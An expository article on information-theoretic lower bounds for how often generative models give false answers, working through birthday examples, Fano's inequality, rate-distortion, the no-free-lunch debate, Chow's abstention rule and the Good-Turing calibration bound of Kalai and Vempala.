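# Information-theoretic lower bounds on how often generative models give false answers

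## What a lower bound on false answers says

Generative models, such as large language models, learn a probability distribution from training data and produce new text by sampling from it. Some of this text contains hallucinations, which are plausible false answers presented as true. Developers have many ways to make hallucinations rarer, but a small body of theory gives lower bounds on their rate. These minimum rates are calculated from how much information about the facts a model received in training or had room to store.

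Birthdays are the usual example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

That test doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3's training data contained the date. If it didn't, the rest of the data would be of little help, because no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. A model can give it reliably only if it has seen and stored it. If all 365 dates are equally likely (leaving out 29 February), any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected error rate on such questions is 364/365, or about 99.7%, however large the model is.

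A model can guess right by luck, and one could even happen to contain the right dates for a thousand strangers. The theorems account for luck by treating the facts themselves as random draws. They show either that no training method gets below a certain error rate on average over those draws, or that any method does so with at most a small probability, such as 1%. "No model can err less than 20% of the time" is shorthand for a statement of this kind.

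The proofs also have to exclude some trivial ways of never being wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that the same is true of a system that combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. Each theorem therefore requires the model to answer, requires its probabilities to agree with the frequencies in its training distribution (calibration), or limits the number of bits it can use for the facts.

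A proof that hallucinations must exist is also much weaker than a proof about their rate, because one false answer in a billion would satisfy the existence claim. *Innovation* (2026), which gives new lower bounds, draws this distinction explicitly.

### Four situations behind a wrong answer

"The model doesn't know" can mean several things. The simplest is that the training data never contained the answer, as with the stranger's birthday. An unseen question can still come from the same distribution as the training questions and happen not to appear in the sample.

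The model may also have failed to retain an answer that was in its training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, compare the model to a compressed database, which has to guess if a record is absent and may return the wrong value if the record is stored in a lossy code. They distinguish training coverage, where the fact was in the data, from effective memory coverage, where the fact has enough of the model's memory to be recalled with some fidelity. A user who receives a wrong date can't tell which was lacking, but the difference affects the remedy, because adding documents to the training set supplies missing facts without enlarging the memory that must hold them.

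A model does not, however, need to store an answer that follows by a rule from what it has learned, such as the sum of 4,817 and 2,266. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining, the initial fitting of a model to a large text corpus, to cause hallucinations about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Models still get some rule-governed questions wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the right answer is 1. This error comes from how the model represents words, not from a lack of information.

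Answering many questions requires both rules and arbitrary facts. A model can derive a person's zodiac sign from their birthday, but only if it has the birthday. Wang and colleagues account for this in their theory by letting one stored base fact answer several derived questions. Rules then reduce the number of independent facts the model must store, but the base facts still take up memory.

Lastly, the questions may come from a shifted distribution, in which they occur with different frequencies than in training. Suppose a model has retained the answers to 90% of questions, weighted by how often they occur in training, and has no information about the other 10%. If it must always answer, it errs on roughly 10% of questions drawn from the training distribution. If users instead ask mostly about their neighbours rather than about celebrities, so that half of their questions are ones the model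 has no information about, the error rate rises to roughly 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which is probably rare in training text and which some models may get wrong even though the answer follows from the wording. Distribution shift can therefore occur alongside any of the other situations.

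A model can be reliably right about a fact without stored information about it only if a rule supplies the answer. The bounds apply to questions that no such rule answers, and most of them assume no distribution shift.

### Three error rates, and what counts as confident

Theorems about "hallucination rates" can bound different quantities, whose values can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same model. Suppose a model has the birthdays of 600 out of 1,000 people and no information on the other 400.

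If the model must give a date for everyone, it gets about 399 of the 400 unknown birthdays wrong, an error rate of 39.9%. Wang and colleagues bound this quantity, the error rate with forced answers, which is the average share of all questions on which the model's answer differs from the true one.

If the model may abstain, the rate of false answers depends on how often it does so. If it says "I don't know" to 200 of the 400 questions and guesses on the others, it gives about 200 false answers, a rate of 20%. If it abstains on all 400, the rate is zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of this sort, defined as the probability that a response lies in the set of errors, which excludes abstentions. The rate also depends on the denominator, since 200 false answers are 20% of the questions asked but 25%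 of the 800 that the model answered.

The false-positive rate applies to a different task, in which the model judges claims instead of producing them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies models that accept or reject claims such as "this person was born on 3 July". Each person has one true birthday claim and 364 false ones, so there are 364,000 false claims about the 1,000 people. If the model accepts the right date for the 600 and one random date for each of the 400, it accepts about 399 false claims, a false-positive rate of 0.11%. Its recall, the fraction of true claims that it accepts, is about 60%.

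So the same ignorance can produce a rate of 39.9%, 20% or 0.11%. Applying a bound on one of these rates to another requires a separate argument.

The meaning of "confident" shifts in a similar way. When a model is forced to answer, every answer counts in full because the model cannot express doubt. Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify responses as valid by accepting any response whose probability exceeds one divided by the number of wrong responses. For birthdays, that threshold is 1/364, or 0.27%, so a date to which the model gives a probability of 0.5% is accepted, though in ordinary speech nobody would call the model confident of it. Guo and Li come closer to the everyday meaning by having the model give each claim a score between 0 and 1 and defining a hallucination as a false claim with a high score.

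### Information, measured in birthdays

The proofs use five quantities from information theory, all measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity X before one learns its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. For 365 equally likely dates, the formula reduces to log₂ 365, about 8.51 bits. A thousand independent birthdays carry about 8,512 bits. If we already know that someone was born in September, the uncertainty falls to log₂ 30, about 4.91 bits.

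Mutual information is the amount by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X is a birthday and Y is its month, knowing the month leaves 4.93 bits of uncertainty on average, so the month carries 3.58 bits about the birthday. Guo and Li define a model's memory budget as the mutual information between the set of true facts and the trained model's state. Wang and colleagues instead allow the memory at most 2^B different states, so it can carry at most B bits about anything. If a birthday is random and the training data contain no information about it, its mutual information with the trained model is zero.

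Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

One way to understand the divergence is as the number of bits it takes to move from a default expectation Q to a better-informed P. If Q gives every date in the year the same probability, the divergence is 8.51 bits when P is certain of 3 July and 3.60 bits when P is spread evenly over September. The average over all the months, weighted by their length, is the 3.58 bits of mutual information above. The order of P and Q matters. With September as the default and the whole year as P, the divergence is infinite, because most of the dates have zero probability under the default. Guo and Li use the divergence to compare the scores a model gives to true claims with the scores it gives to false ones. A divergence of zero means that the scores don't distinguish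 true claims from false ones.

The data-processing inequality is the rule that processing cannot create information. If someone computes Y from W alone, perhaps with the help of coin flips, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; W)

If a clerk records only the month of a birth, the note can give at most 3.58 bits of information about the date, however cleverly anyone studies it. In a language model, X is the facts in the training data, W is the trained parameters and Y is the answers. Reasoning longer before answering cannot recover a fact that the parameters lost. Looking the fact up can recover it, but then the answer no longer depends on W alone, so the memory theorems exclude retrieval from outside sources.

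The rate-distortion function tells how much memory one saves by tolerating errors. It is the fewest bits per item that allow reconstruction with an average error of at most D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all reconstructions X̂ of X with average error at most D

For K equally likely answers, with every wrong answer counting as one error, Wang and colleagues give the standard formula

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

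where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. The formula holds for D between 0 and 1 − 1/K, the error rate of random guessing. With K = 365, perfect recall takes the full 8.51 bits per birthday. An error rate of 10% takes 7.19 bits, an error rate of 50% takes 3.26, and guessing takes none.

Wang and colleagues explain the saving by counting. If 100 dates in a list of 1,000 may be wrong, one stored list can stand in for every true list that differs from it in 100 positions, with any of 364 other dates in each. The code therefore needs fewer distinct lists, and fewer bits to identify one. The best code needs about 7,190 bits for the thousand birthdays, while storing 900 of them perfectly and guessing the rest would take about 7,660. However, every date the best code returns is equally likely to be wrong, so nothing marks the errors.

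### How to read the inequality

A lower bound has the form "error rate ≥ b" and holds only under the assumptions of its theorem. Some of these assumptions make the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues assume training data free of errors, and they expect realistic data to raise the error rate further. Wang and colleagues let the model look up which people it has records on, and count only the memory it uses for the dates. When assumptions like these fail in practice, the true minimum error rate should be higher than b.

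Other assumptions make the model's task harder. Wang and colleagues draw every answer at random, which leaves no pattern for the model to use, and they describe this as a null model rather than a picture of real knowledge. People named Noël are probably born in late December more often than chance would predict, and a model that has learned this can have an error rate below 364/365 on their birthdays. A measured rate below the bound means that some assumption fails for that model or those facts, not that the theorem is wrong, and it is useful to find out which assumption fails. For instance, a chat model that has learned to abstain may no longer be calibrated.

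A bound may also be far below the rate at which models actually give false answers. References to books and articles tend to recur across web pages, CVs and other papers, so a bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data is low for them. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues see no contradiction, and suggest that models may make these errors because they represent such facts poorly. The gap can be large even when a bound cannot be improved. Wang and colleagues show that ideal codes come arbitrarily close to their bound as the number of facts grows, so nobody can improve the formula within their assumptions, but they do not claim that language models use such codes.

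Many of the formulas are a main term minus several corrections. If the main term is 5% and the corrections add up to 8%, the lower bound on the error rate is −3%, which every model satisfies. Kalai and colleagues call their bound "uninformative" for country capitals, because most capitals appear many times in the training data and the main term is zero. People have observed that models rarely hallucinate about capitals, but the bound doesn't imply this, since it would also hold if models got every capital wrong.

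## Questions never seen in training, when the model must answer

Suppose a question has K possible answers, all equally likely, and nothing the model retains carries any information about which one is right. The model must still give one of them. Write q(a) for the probability that it gives answer a. The right answer is independent of the model's choice, so the chance that the two coincide is

P(right) = Σ q(a) · (1/K) = 1/K

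because the q(a) add up to 1. A forced answer is therefore wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The error is higher only if the model sometimes answers outside the list, for example with 31 February. Neither the number of parameters nor the training method appears in the proof. A model that answers "1 January" for everyone has the same expected error as one that spreads its guesses over the year.

Wang and colleagues measured this guessing floor in fine-tuned language models. They made up names, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and trained the models on some of the pairs. With ten labels the floor is 90%, and the error rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stayed near 90% on names whose labels were left out of training. Because the labels were random, a much lower rate would have pointed to a leak in the experiment, so the result is more a check on the set-up than on the theorem.

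The minimum error rate also depends on how many answers are possible. A model that has no information about when a person was born will get their birthday wrong 99.7% of the time, their zodiac sign about 92% of the time, and the half of the year about 50% of the time. These rates differ even though the model has the same information in each case, so error rates from multiple-choice tests and open questions aren't directly comparable.

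### Partial evidence and Fano's inequality

A model often has some evidence about an answer without having the answer itself. Robert Fano, an information theorist at MIT, derived the standard bound for this situation in the early 1950s. Let X be the right answer, Y everything the model has to go on, and e the probability that the model's answer X̂ is wrong. Then

h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(X | Y)

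where h(e) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The right side is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the evidence. If it is large, e must be large too.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the left side by imagining someone who sees the model's answer and wants to find the true one. This person first asks whether the model was right, and the reply gives at most h(e) bits. The model is wrong a fraction e of the time, and finding the true answer among the remaining K − 1 candidates then takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits.

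The proof makes this exact. Let E be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Anyone who knows both X and X̂ also knows E, so including E adds no uncertainty:

H(X | X̂) = H(X, E | X̂) = H(E | X̂) + H(X | E, X̂)

H(E | X̂) is at most h(e), because knowing X̂ cannot make E more uncertain on average. H(X | E, X̂) is at most e · log₂(K − 1), because a right answer leaves no uncertainty and a wrong one leaves at most K − 1 possibilities. The model computes X̂ from Y, so H(X | Y) ≤ H(X | X̂) by the data-processing inequality, and the stated inequality follows.

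A birthday carries 8.51 bits. If the model has 3 bits of evidence about it, 5.51 bits of uncertainty remain, and solving h(e) + 8.508e = 5.51 gives an error of at least 0.53. For equally likely answers Scarlett and Cevher also give a shorter form, which replaces h(e) by its maximum of 1 bit and K − 1 by K:

e ≥ 1 − (I(X; Y) + 1) / log₂ K

This gives 1 − 4/8.51, again 0.53, because h(e) is very close to 1 when e is near one half. The short form is weaker for other values of e. With no evidence, the full inequality gives the guessing floor of 99.7%, while the short form gives only 88%. For yes-or-no questions the short form is useless because its right side is never positive, but the full inequality shows that half a bit of evidence leaves an error of at least 11%.

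Whether a model can reach 53% depends on the kind of evidence it has. The following cases all average 3 bits per birthday.

| Evidence | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|
| For everyone, a date that is right 47% of the time and otherwise a random wrong date | 53% |
| The exact date for 35% of people, nothing for the rest | 65% |
| For everyone, the eighth of the year that contains the birthday | 98% |

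Fano's inequality holds for every kind of evidence that carries the same number of bits, so its bound can't exceed the lowest of these figures. When the evidence rules dates out completely, as in the last row, counting only the remaining dates gives a better bound. About 46 equally likely dates remain, so even the best guess is wrong about 98% of the time. Scarlett and Cevher give a conditional version of the inequality that counts answers in this way.

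For equally likely answers, H(X | Y) equals log₂ K − I(X; Y), and Fano's inequality becomes

I(X; Y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

The right side is the rate-distortion function with e in place of D, so the same calculation applies to a fact that the model saw in training but stored in too few bits.

### Skewed answers and learned rules

If some answers are more common than others, a model with no evidence about the individual case does best by always giving the most common one. Its error rate is one minus that answer's share of cases. Suppose, to exaggerate a real tendency, that half of all people named Noël were born on 25 December and the other half evenly over the remaining 364 days. The entropy of a Noël's birthday is 5.25 bits, compared with 8.51 if all 365 days were equally likely. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of 50%, which a model reaches by answering "25 December"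 for every Noël.

Fano's inequality gives a weaker bound for other kinds of skew. If a child was born around midnight between 3 and 4 July and the two dates are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains and even the best guess is wrong half the time. With K = 365, the inequality gives a floor of only 7%. Setting K = 2, the number of possible dates, is enough to recover the 50%. Scarlett and Cevher warn that the bound may be too weak to be useful when the entropy is far below log₂ K. Ho and Verdú, in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, derive a tight relation that takes the distribution of answers into account.

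If a learned rule and the model's stored facts determine the answer, no uncertainty remains, so H(X | Y) and the floor are both zero. Wang and colleagues give a formula for such derived answers that can be used to calculate how far rules lower the floor. For example, with 5,000 equally frequent questions, ten possible answers to each, and 250 base facts in the training data, the floor is 85.5% if each fact answers one question, because 95% of the questions cannot be answered from the facts. If each fact answers ten questions, that share drops to half and the floor falls to 45%.

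### The same model on different questions

Most sets of questions mix things the model has seen with things it hasn't. Let s be the share of questions in use that are unseen and that have K equally likely answers, with no evidence for any of them. The model errs on at least 1 − 1/K of these, and its errors on the other questions can't be fewer than zero, so

error rate ≥ s(1 − 1/K)

| Unseen share s | K = 2 | K = 12 | K = 365 |
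|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 91.7% | 99.7% |

The share s weights each question by how often users ask it, not by how often it appeared in training, so the floor changes when users ask a different mix of questions. Suppose the training data contain the answers to 500 of 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. The floor is 81% if users ask all 5,000 equally often, zero if they ask only those 500, and 90% if they ask only the other 4,500. A floor quoted for a model is therefore meaningful only if the questions it applies to are specified.

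To bound the share of unseen questions in use, one has to assume a limit on how far the distribution in use differs from the training distribution. If no question is more than five times as likely in use as in training, unseen questions that make up 2% of the training distribution can make up at most 10% of the questions in use. Without such a limit, questions that made up a negligible part of the training distribution could make up all the questions in use.

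Machine-learning researchers call learning under such a shift domain adaptation. In slides titled *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David notes that most statistical guarantees for learning assume the environment doesn't change. He and his co-authors also proved a guarantee for shifted distributions, which Tian (2024) states in *Lecture 2*. The bound has four terms. The first two are the best error achievable on the training distribution and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The other two account for the shift. One measures how often the right answer to a question differs between training and use, and the other is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of questions.

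Those two terms limit how much a fixed model's error can rise. In the earlier example, the share of questions the model has no information about rose from 10% to 50%. If nothing else changed, the total variation distance is 0.4, so the model's error can rise by at most 40 percentage points. It rises by almost exactly that much, so the limit is close to the best possible in this example. However, a large shift still allows a large rise in error.

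The negative results concern learners that see answered questions from the training distribution and unanswered ones from the distribution in use. For birthdays, this means knowing whom users will ask about but not when those people were born. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies what one must assume about the two distributions for learning to succeed in this setting. One assumption it examines is that a single classifier has low error on both. This is not enough by itself, as arbitrary facts like birthdays show. A complete table of birthdays would be right about both celebrities and neighbours, but a learner that has seen only the celebrities' dates cannot tell that table from others that agree on the celebrities.

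Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the range of possible questions grows. Most of these examples can be unanswered questions, which help when the answers follow a pattern. When the facts are arbitrary, unanswered questions contain no information about the answers, so they don't reduce the minimum error rate from guessing.

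### Averaging over all possible worlds

The guessing floor resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. They are usually taken to mean that no learning algorithm is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

If every assignment of labels is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and must predict the other two. There are four possibilities for the remaining pair. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both in one of them, wrong about one in two, and wrong about both in one, so its average error is one half. Lattimore and Hutter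 (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version with K labels, where the average error on unseen cases is exactly 1 − 1/K.

The theorems thus assume that all possible worlds are equally likely, as the guessing floor does for strangers' birthdays, and critics object to this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and co-authors, who call a world with equally likely classifications "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Lattimore and Hutter point out that in such a world, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They propose giving more weight to worlds that a short computer program can describe. With this weighting, they prove that some algorithm beats random guessing on yes-or-no labels, though they call the result "extremely weak". They also note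 that some unequal weightings still make all algorithms perform the same.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert defends the theorems and denies that they are an argument for a uniform distribution over problems, which he describes as a tool for proving other results. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it actually meets, and observing that this distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm fits it. Wolpert argued in 1996 that the burden of proof is on people who use a particular algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution, and that he hasn't done so.

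They do accept a weaker statement that needs no averaging. Every algorithm that works from data alone performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well. One version, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, concerns yes-or-no labels and a learner that has seen at most half of the possible cases. For any such learner, there is a world where its expected error over all cases is at least 1/4. The formula above, s(1 − 1/K), gives the same number when s is 1/2 and K is 2. If the average error over all worlds is at least 1/4, the error in at least one world must be at least 1/4. This doesn't show that our world is one of the bad ones.

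For hallucinations, the dispute is about which facts can be treated as random. Treating all possible answers as equally likely works well for strangers' birthdays but very badly for the colour of tomorrow's sky. The guessing floor needs this only for the facts it covers, where the assumption is well justified. Concluding that models must fail on unseen questions in general extends the assumption to all such questions, which the critics reject.

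### What the requirement to answer contributes

None of these lower bounds applies to false answers if the model may abstain, since a model that always abstains gives no false answers. Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable count abstentions as hallucinations. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all models in some class alongside all possible inputs, and define the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second on the second, and so on. Every model returns an output for every input, and any output that differs from the defined truth is a hallucination, even "I don't know". The proof therefore shows that no model in the list can be right about everything, but it does not rule out a model that never gives a false answer.

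C. K. Chow worked out when a system should abstain in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Let a false answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and an abstention d, which lies between 0 and 1. If the model's most likely answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is the better choice when 1 − p < d, or

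p > t, where t = 1 − d

If a false answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, d is 0.1 and the model should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If a test gives an abstention the same mark as a wrong answer, d is 1, the threshold is zero, and the model should always guess. The rule assumes that p is the real chance of being right. If a model assigns 95% to guesses that are right half the time, it will give those answers even with a 90% threshold, and half of them will be false.

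Chow's rule also gives the fewest false answers for any number of questions the model has to answer. Suppose a model answers one question and abstains on another where it has a better chance of being right. Swapping the two keeps the number of answers the same and lowers the expected number of false ones. The best policy is therefore to answer the questions with the highest p, and the floor depends on how many questions the model must answer.

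For example, a model might identify 600 of 1,000 birthdays exactly, narrow another 200 to two equally likely dates each, and have no evidence about the remaining 200.

| Threshold t | Questions answered | Expected false answers | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 299 | 29.9% |

If the model must answer 700 questions, the minimum is 50 expected false answers, and at 900 it is about 200. As the required number rises, each extra answer adds more expected false answers, from half of one for a birthday with two candidate dates to almost one for a birthday with no evidence. In a simpler case, the model is certain of everything except an unseen share s and must answer a share a of all questions. The minimum expected number of false answers, as a share of all questions, is then zero up to a = 1 − s and (a − 1 + s)(1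 − 1/K) above that, reaching s(1 − 1/K) only when the model must answer everything.

A model that may abstain can still have too little information to be useful. Suppose it never gives a false date and has an average of 3 bits of evidence per birthday, which leaves 5.51 of the original 8.51 bits of uncertainty. No uncertainty remains when it answers, so the 5.51-bit average must come entirely from the people on whom it abstains. Each of them can contribute at most 8.51 bits, so the model must abstain on at least 5.51/8.51 of the people, or about 65%. It can abstain on that few only if its evidence consists of exact dates for the other 35%.

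## The missing-mass bound for calibrated models

A model that is forced to answer has an error rate of at least s(1 − 1/K), where s is the share of questions that are unseen. Nobody can count the facts that a training set lacks, but researchers can estimate s from the training set if the questions come from the training distribution. Kalai and Vempala combined this estimate with a calibration requirement to obtain a bound for models that write freely and don't have to answer anything.

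### Estimating what a sample missed

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate at Bletchley Park while breaking German Enigma ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose ten training documents each report what somebody had for lunch, and six different lunches appear among them.

| Lunch | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that report it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

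Three of the ten documents report a lunch that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 3/10. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next document has a 30% chance of reporting a new lunch.

To see why, remove one of the ten documents at random and check whether the other nine report the same lunch. They don't if the removed document was one of the three singletons, which happens 30% of the time. The removed document came from the same source as the next one will, so the singleton rate is on average equal to the missing mass of a sample with one document fewer. In symbols, if each lunch has its own probability p,

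average singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

average missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of documents. The two averages differ by at most 1/n.

The argument assumes independent draws from a fixed source, but it works for any distribution of lunches. Kalai and Vempala use a known guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass and the singleton rate differ by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n). For ten documents this limit is more than 1, so it rules nothing out, since both quantities lie between 0 and 1. For a million documents and δ = 1%, the limit is about 0.7 percentage points.

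Even a corpus the size of the web may contain many singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers make an effort to remove duplicates from training data. Also, when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

### Random worlds and calibrated models

In Kalai and Vempala's model, a language model generates documents without a prompt (Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to prompts and abstentions). Each document contains at most one claim, for example that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A source distribution over documents is drawn from a distribution over possible worlds, and n training documents are then drawn independently from that source. The training algorithm may take into account which worlds are likely, but it learns about the actual world only from the training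 documents.

A "fact" here is any statement the source can produce, and every other plausible statement is a hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, which hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination, and a mistake in Wikipedia would count as a fact. Kalai and Vempala exclude mistakes by assuming error-free training data.

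The bound also requires facts to be sparse, meaning that there are at least eˢ false statements for every true one, for some large s. For example, if a person eats one of 100 dishes at one of 1,000 restaurants, then one possible statement about that day's lunch is true and 99,999 are false.

The most important assumption is regularity, which requires that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. This holds, for example, if the true statements are a random selection from all plausible ones and their frequencies follow a power law in random order. It doesn't quite hold for lunches, because a report of what Alexa Wilkins ate on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for her that day. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the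 average unseen statement. If half of all lunches are unseen, r is about 2, because the ruled-out alternatives to seen lunches halve the average probability.

The last ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a generative model, Kalai and Vempala group together all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if it gives each group the same total probability as the source does, or

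g(y) = p(B)/|B| for every statement y in group B

where g is the model's distribution, p is the source's and |B| is the number of statements in the group. If the source produces one statement 4% of the time and another 2% of the time, a calibrated model can give 3% to both. A perfect copy of the source is calibrated, but so is a model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible statements and is almost always wrong. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the source's distribution after averaging within groups, so it lies between 0 and 1.

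This definition applies to claims, not words. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish rather than plausible falsehoods.

### Why calibration puts probability on false statements

Suppose the source produces statements from the training data 80% of the time and unseen facts 20% of the time, and that a vast number of falsehoods are as plausible as the unseen facts.

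| What the model does | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats training statements only | 0% | 20% |
| Spreads 20% evenly over all unseen statements and matches the source on the rest | almost 20% | 0% |
| Spreads everything evenly over all plausible statements | almost 100% | 0% |
| Copies the source exactly | 0% | 0% |

The model in the last row would have to encode which unseen statements are true, and the training data don't contain this information. A training algorithm could produce such a model only by extraordinary luck. Otherwise, a calibrated model has to give the unseen statements at least about as much probability as the source does, and nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

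Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes this precise. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random world and training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The proof starts from the fact that the hallucination rate is the probability the model gives to all unseen statements minus the probability it gives to unseen facts. The subtracted probability is tiny on average, however the model distributes probability among unseen statements, because each one has the same chance of being true. That chance is at most the number of facts divided by the number of unseen statements.

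The remaining step is to show that the model's total probability on unseen statements can't be far below the missing mass. By definition, this total differs by at most the miscalibration from the probability the source gives those statements after averaging. Averaging can move probability from unseen facts to seen ones, but only if they share a group. Since the model can't distinguish unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, the unseen statements it groups with seen facts are almost all false, and little probability moves. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Applying it here gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and produces the term 3e⁻ˢ/δ. The square-root term comes from replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate.

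For example, take a million training documents, a singleton rate of 20%, a miscalibration of 2%, a million falsehoods for each fact and δ = 1%. The error terms are then 0.03 and 0.6 percentage points, so the hallucination rate is at least 17.3%.

Birthdays are less favourable because each true date has only 364 false alternatives. With δ = 1%, the term 3e⁻ˢ/δ is 82 percentage points, which leaves no bound unless the singleton rate is above 82%. With δ = 10%, it is still 8 points. In both cases the term is also multiplied by the factor r. A model that spreads its guesses over many people's unseen birthdays will get almost all of them wrong, but the proof can't guarantee this with 99% confidence because it relies on Markov's inequality.

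Singleton rates can vary widely between kinds of statements, and Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies to each kind separately, with slightly larger error terms. If half of all lunch reports are singletons, a calibrated model should hallucinate about half of the lunches it reports, regardless of how often it hallucinates on other subjects.

The main term cannot be improved without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that generates a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random training fact otherwise. Its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate, and its miscalibration is close to zero for large samples. The algorithm is useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration does not require a higher hallucination rate.

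### Giving up calibration

The theorem doesn't rule out avoiding hallucinations through miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala show that a miscalibrated model can hallucinate rarely and still predict text well on average. If any language model is changed to output only the word "yay" 99% of the time, it hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its prediction loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. They also note that OpenAI found GPT-4 to be less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning, and they regard this as consistent with post-training reducing hallucinations while making calibration worse.

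However, miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination, and the theorem subtracts it regardless of its direction. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and a model gives every training statement a quarter less probability than the source does. It spreads the remaining 40% evenly over a vast number of unseen statements. Its miscalibration is 20%, so the bound is about zero, but the model hallucinates almost 40% of the time.

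Das and Srivastava avoid this problem by replacing calibration with the innovation rate, the probability that the model produces something outside its training data. They keep the assumptions that facts are sparse and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain only facts. Conversely, if there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, a model that innovates at all also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, because any unseen statement it can produce has at most a K/|U| chance of being a fact.

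They then prove two bounds on the rate:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − K/(δ|U|).
- With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1.

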